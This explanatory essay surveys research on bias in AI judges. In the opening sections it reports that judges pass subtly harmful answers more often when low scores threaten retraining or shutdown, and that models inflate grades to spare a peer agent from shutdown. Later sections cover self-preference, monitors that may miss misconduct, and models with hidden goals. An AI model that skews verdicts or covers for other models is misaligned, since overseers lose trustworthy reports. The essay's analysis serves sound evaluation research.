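### When a score has consequences

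A judge might also change its verdict because of what will happen to the model it is judging. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Over Content* by having three models label the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. The answers ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, and included subtly harmful ones that a lenient judge might pass.

Each judge marked the answers under four system prompts. The first mentioned no consequences. The second added that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, the third that they would be shut down, and the fourth that models with consistently high safety scores would be released to millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgements. The table gives the share of subtly harmful answers that each judge called unsafe, for two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and WildGuard.

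| Judge and set of requests | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
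| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The paper's headline result is DeepSeek-R1's fall from 33.1% to 23.3%, or about 15 answers out of 150, when high scores earned wider use. The threat of shutdown had a much smaller effect on the same answers. An appendix contains a larger fall, from 73.8% to 61.3%, in DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on flawed answers to general questions, also under the promise of wider use.

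Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons on the two sets of harmful requests as lenient, but that count includes comparisons in which nothing changed. Their detailed tables show 46 falls, 16 rises and 10 ties. Falls still clearly outnumber rises, though the comparisons aren't independent, because each judge's results under the three kinds of consequence share one baseline. If that baseline happened to be strict, all three results would look lenient.

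Leniency sometimes makes verdicts more accurate. Without any mention of consequences, Qwen2.5 wrongly called 10% of the clearly safe HarmBench answers unsafe. That fell to 7.3% with each kind of consequence mentioned.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no placebo. The baseline prompt was one short sentence, while the others added a passage headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". Gupta and colleagues didn't test a passage of the same length and urgency that mentioned no consequences, so nobody can tell how much of the leniency came from the stakes. Wang's irrelevant remarks about meetings made models less willing to revise their estimates in every setting, so extra text alone can change what a model does.

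Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of wider use to make judges stricter, since a bad model could then harm more people. The judges became more lenient instead, which they call a paradox. The result would not be paradoxical if the judges were favouring the model under evaluation, since a lenient verdict would spare that model retraining or shutdown and earn it more users. But the results also fit a general reaction to an urgent passage. A prompt in which a low score helped the model, perhaps by winning it extra development money, could separate the two explanations.

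They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But the search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", some of which should have turned up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. Finding none may mean that the program wasn't reading the reasoning properly. Maier and colleagues' own program had a similar fault and recorded empty replies because some models' text arrived in a different field.

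Even if the stakes caused all of the leniency, the judge itself had nothing to lose, because only the model it was judging faced retraining or shutdown. The closest human comparison is a technician who passes a doubtful heater to save its designer's job.

### Grading a colleague

Loyalty to a colleague can create a conflict of interest just as money can. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports that models sometimes act to protect another model from shutdown without being asked. Sometimes they do this by deliberately introducing errors into their work, including inflated grades.

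In one of the tasks, a model marks 20 answers by another AI agent it has worked with before, and the company will stop using that agent if the score is too low. The researchers chose answers bad enough that an honest score would fall below the threshold, so a passing grade shows either favouritism or poor marking. They also varied how well the two had worked together. Models protected agents more when they had been cooperative, a difference that poor marking alone shouldn't produce.

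A 2026 replication suggests that solidarity among AI systems does not explain why models protect an AI agent they are evaluating. When the agent was replaced with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. The samples were small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, and the comparison covered other protective acts as well as inflated grades.

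These results fit a general reluctance to cause someone's dismissal better than they fit loyalty to AI systems. Either way, the judge shouldn't know whose work it is marking or what will happen if the work fails. This takes little effort when a judge marks single answers, but it is harder to arrange when the judge is an agent that reads company files and messages.

### Motivated reasoning in models

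Models might have picked up motivated judgement from the human writing they learn from. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by repeating four earlier studies of political opinion with ten models. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. The researchers gave the models the same information and questions, and checked whether the models' opinions changed across conditions as people's had.

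The models showed no humanlike pattern. Many declined to give an opinion so often that 18 of the 40 comparisons between a model and a study had too little data. Three of the other 22 showed a significant positive correlation with the human results, and none of those correlations was strong. The models also rated the strength of arguments differently from how people did.

This counts against the idea that a model simply inherits human motivated judgement, but it doesn't show that models are impartial. The human effect depends on belonging to a party, and Pate and colleagues deliberately gave the models no identity or background, so the models had little party loyalty to be reminded of. The studies also involved no client, payment or preferred score.

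The experiment with forensic psychologists would be a better model for a test of AI judges. Researchers could tell an AI judge, at random, that the prosecution or the defence had hired it, without instructing it to favour either. If its risk scores shifted in favour of the side named, it would show the same bias as the psychologists, and researchers would not need to establish whether it wanted anything.

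## When a model grades its own work or training

An AI judge that grades its own answer is an interested party even if nobody has assigned it a side. Developers often use the same model, or two closely related ones, to write answers and score them, and they may use the scores to train the next model. Several early studies reported that judges favour their own answers. Much of that apparent favouritism was ordinary poor marking, but training on the scores can make either fault persist.

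### When picking your own answer is a bias

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. To measure it, researchers use questions with known answers, or ask independent judges, and count how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer was worse. Counting every time a judge picks itself can overstate the bias, because a strong model that picks itself 80% of the time may have written the better answer that often.

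Even those cases can mislead. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, so it will also struggle to tell other models' right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in which its own answer is wrong and a rival's is right, and it picks its own in 30 of them. Now replace its answers with a third model's wrong answers to the same questions, and suppose the judge picks those in 27 cases. Only the difference is self-preference:

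30% (its own wrong answers) − 27% (another model's wrong answers) = 3 percentage points.

The judge still makes 30 mistakes, which matters to anyone relying on it, but a stranger's wrong answers would have done almost as well.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues devised this comparison in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), and one of their results nearly matches the example. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, preferred its own translation in 31% of the 543 cases in which that translation was the worse one. That rate was only 3.1 percentage points higher than the rate at which it preferred other models' inferior translations.

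### Do judges recognise themselves?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is a major source of the idea that model judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. The paper tested models on summaries of news articles and found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Recognition may therefore cause the preference, though a correlation can't prove it.

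Roytburg and colleagues repeated this study and three others with the added comparison. On the news summaries, the favouritism reversed, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 choosing other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own inferior ones. GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior, so a gap that large may partly reflect its preferences, but these tests no longer showed any sign of self-preference.

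The other tests covered mathematics, code, general knowledge, reading, translation and open-ended questions, in 50 combinations of judge and task. The table shows a few of them, with the news summaries for comparison.

| Judge and task | Picked its own inferior answer | Part of that which is self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, translation | 31.0% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended questions | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
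| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The paper's main result is that the judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure averages 50 percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge turned out to prefer other models' wrong answers. Averaging the underlying rates instead gives a similar reduction of 88%. Judges picked their own inferior answers 39% of the time, and about 5 percentage points of that was self-preference.

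The comparison shows that a judge would have made most of its mistakes whoever wrote the answer, but it doesn't show why. The judge might be guessing, or it might favor confident wrong answers from anyone, so "uncertainty" may be too narrow a word for those mistakes.

The average also doesn't show that a few judges strongly prefer their own work. Larger models tended to keep more of this preference after the correction, although the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 cases.

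### A taste for familiar answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in much newer models. They had eight models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

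All eight judges favoured themselves on this measure, but two simpler measures gave quite different results for some of them.

| Judge | Places higher than other judges ranked the same answer | Extra points on a 0–5 scale, compared with other judges | Rivals' answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
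| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, which can happen if it scored the other models' answers even more harshly. Qwen's answers were the weakest of the eight, so it seldom ranked them above a rival's, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Opus almost always ranked its own answers first. The other judges ranked them second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one place.

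These results don't show that the judges were wrong, because doctors had not yet finished ranking the answers. A judge may also favour an answer because it makes the same mistake itself. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy will repeat the error in its own answer and again when it grades that answer. Ansari and colleagues' measure would count this as self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues' would not count it if another model had made the same mistake. The two studies' figures therefore aren't directly comparable.

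Hiding the authors' names did not prevent the bias. The judges ranked the answers to 200 of the questions both with and without names. Their own answers gained 1.24 places when the names were hidden and 1.15 when they were visible.

The judges may have been responding to a familiar way of writing. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge saw its own answers, but some saw answers from another model in the same family. Across 9,312 judgements, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in that family than from other judges.

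Measurements of this preference have to account for differences in answer quality. Comparing how each judge treated its own family's answers and other families' answers made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi unbiased, but this was partly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers put the bias at 7.6 points for both.

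Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. On average, a judge gave each word or word fragment in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave those in other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They don't claim that predictability caused the preference, but the result is consistent with judges preferring familiar text.

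In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences, then rated all 300 selections on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model had recognisable habits. About half the time, a simple program could identify which model had made a selection, compared with 10% by chance. Seven judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but some models were better at choosing. After adjusting for that and for each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the judges' average preference for their own selections was practically zero.

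The judges gave higher scores to selections labeled "your own selection" than to those labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. The difference was 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on the criterion, and all ten judges favored selections labeled as their own.

This seems to conflict with the medical study, where naming the authors slightly reduced the bias. One possible reason is that a model may not connect its product name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. The judges rating story ingredients also had less information, so a label could have influenced them more. Repeating the medical study with the words "your own answer" would help separate these explanations.

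Familiarity can't fully explain how models grade their own work, because some models mark themselves down. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare answers that two other AI judges had rated equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, whereas it chose a given answer in 42% of comparable pairs between other models. It would be odd for so many models to favour others' answers if models shared a motive to promote themselves. However, the result depends on the two AI judges, and Claude may have detected faults in its own answers that they missed.

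Hiding authorship is therefore still worth doing, but a developer also needs judges from unrelated model families. Yang and colleagues found that making a judge compare two answers separately on accuracy, depth and three other criteria also reduced the bias of the most biased models, by 31.5% on average.

### How a judge's mistakes enter training

In training with an AI judge, a model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Random scoring mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but if the judge consistently overrates something, the model learns to produce more of it.

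Length is a plausible example. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage because they contain more information, but a model trained by a judge that rewards length itself will learn to pad its answers.

Suppose a model can write a plain answer that independent experts would score at 70, or a padded one they would score at 68. The judge also gives plain answers 70 but gives padded ones 73. A second judge from the same family gives padded answers 72. Training raises the share of padded answers from 20% to 90%. These figures are illustrative.

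| Average score | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used in training | 70.6 | 72.7 | +2.1 |
| Related judge | 70.4 | 71.8 | +1.4 |
| Independent experts | 69.6 | 68.2 | −1.4 |

The developer sees two judges rate the model as improved, although it has become worse. The second judge shares the first one's mistake, so it isn't a proper back-check.

This can happen without any self-preference, since the same model wrote both kinds of answer. In self-rewarding training, which researchers proposed in 2024, one model writes answers, scores them and learns from the scores. It never compares its work with another model's, so a preference for its own work makes no difference. The danger is that it makes the same mistakes when judging as when writing. In the example with 100 pairs, the 27 wrong answers that the judge would accept from anyone are therefore a bigger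 problem for training than the 3 points of self-preference.

A judge's preference for related models matters when a developer compares its new model with others. Developers often train a model on text written by an older one. If the older model or a close relative then acts as judge, it may favour the new model for having learned its style. Researchers named this problem "preference leakage" in 2025. Awuni and colleagues distinguish it from the family preference they measured, which doesn't depend on who wrote the training data. The effect they found was 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of one popular ranking, which suggests how much a related judge could affect a comparison.

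Despite these problems, AI feedback can produce real improvements. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a scientific conference in which two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote papers, and one of the two also reviewed them alongside human papers on the same topics. The AI papers scored higher in 66% of comparisons and the human papers in 26%. Human reviewers rightly did not share this preference, since the models had predicted the results of their experiments instead of running them. Yet human reviewers also found that papers revised using the AI reviews had improved. A biased reviewer's own scores still can't be used to determine how much of the improvement is real.

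### When Claude measures Claude's work

Developers also use their models to measure how much of their research the models do. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September 2026 it published a prototype measure of that share, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index put the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

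IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and models had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator then rated the level of automation from 0 to 5.

The 26% depends on the distinction between levels 3 and 4. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at level 3 Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at level 4 it does most of the task from a general instruction and a person supervises. A researcher who corrected Claude several times could reasonably describe her work as either level.

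Small errors at this boundary could therefore change the result noticeably. Suppose Claude actually leads 200 of 1,000 tasks and collaborates on 720. If the evaluator rates one in ten of the collaborative tasks too high and one in twenty of the tasks Claude leads too low, the index will be 26% instead of 20%.

Such errors are less likely to explain the rise since February, if Anthropic used the same method for both months. An evaluator that rated a tenth of the collaborative tasks too high would have reported more than 1% in February, unless collaborative tasks made up less than a tenth of the work then. The index is therefore better evidence that Claude's share has grown than that it is exactly 26%.

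A separate Claude evaluator can catch slips that the first one made. But both may interpret the records in the same way, and the evidence on model families suggests that related models have similar preferences. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices and monitor key measurements. These evaluators could re-rate a random sample of tasks, with help from the people who did the work and a model from another developer. A sample of 300 tasks would measure a share of 26% to within about five percentage points.

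Asking people instead of Claude would not necessarily solve the problem. In its February risk report, Anthropic based its case about automated research partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that case and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other criticisms, METR faulted the survey's sample size and framing, and cited earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

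Automated checks also determine which of the agents' actions people review. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitoring system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. If the automated stages all miss the same kind of misconduct, the weekly totals will look reassuring. Reading a random sample of the records the system didn't flag would show how much it misses.

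### The developer's interest and the model's

Anthropic is the interested party in its index, and it chose the categories, the scale, the evaluator and what to publish. It is unclear which result Anthropic would prefer, as with METR's estimate of the company's research speed, although a high figure would also support its chief executive's call for a coordinated slowdown. Readers can at least allow for this interest, because they know whose models rated the work.

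In the medical study, the developer's interest is easier to overlook. The two OpenAI judges favored their own answers most strongly, and Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models were the most common judges in medical AI testing. OpenAI could gain from such a test without paying anyone or knowing about it. The researchers running the test might have no stake in the result and might simply have picked a popular judge.

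None of this shows that a model wants its own work to score well. A Claude evaluator might overrate Claude's share of the work because Claude's agents keep fluent records of what they did, while a human colleague's most important decision was made in a conversation that nobody wrote down. Researchers could test for favouritism by replacing "Claude" in the records with the name of another company's model. If the ratings fell, that would show that the name affects them, but not that Claude had anything to gain. The earlier experiments with threats of retraining couldn't show that either.

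The remedy depends on whose interest is biasing the result. If the developer's preferences shaped the index, someone else should choose the tasks and the scale. If the evaluator favours its own name or style, the developer can hide the name and use a different model as the evaluator. A model with a goal of its own would be harder to correct for, because it might behave differently whenever it suspected a test.

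### Paying a model to report on itself

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered to compensate a model for revealing its objections to its training. The offer rewarded unwelcome news, whereas a manufacturer usually pays for good news.

The offer resembles the bonus for a laboratory that documents a fault, except that researchers cannot verify a model's statement that it objects to its training. The model could invent an objection to earn the compensation, or object only because it infers from the offer that the researchers expect an objection.

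Researchers can check how the model behaves under an offer like this by asking the same question with and without the offer, changing the wording, and testing whether the model resists the tasks it says it objects to. They can also prove that they kept their promise, which matters because the model has no way to enforce the deal. But they can't tell from its answers whether it really objects, values the compensation, or has withheld other objections.

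Researchers could check how models grade their own training by using models whose objections to it are already known. For example, they could train 100 copies of a model to pursue a hidden goal that conflicts with the copies' later training, and leave another 100 without a hidden goal.

| Condition | Copies with a hidden goal that object | Copies without one that object | Chance that a copy that objects has a hidden goal |
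|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Payment | 60 | 20 | 75% |

In this illustration, payment uncovers twice as many hidden goals but makes each objection less reliable. That may be worthwhile if researchers can investigate every objection, but may not be if they have to act on objections without checking them. Researchers would also have to assume that a model reveals a goal they gave it about as readily as one it developed during ordinary training.
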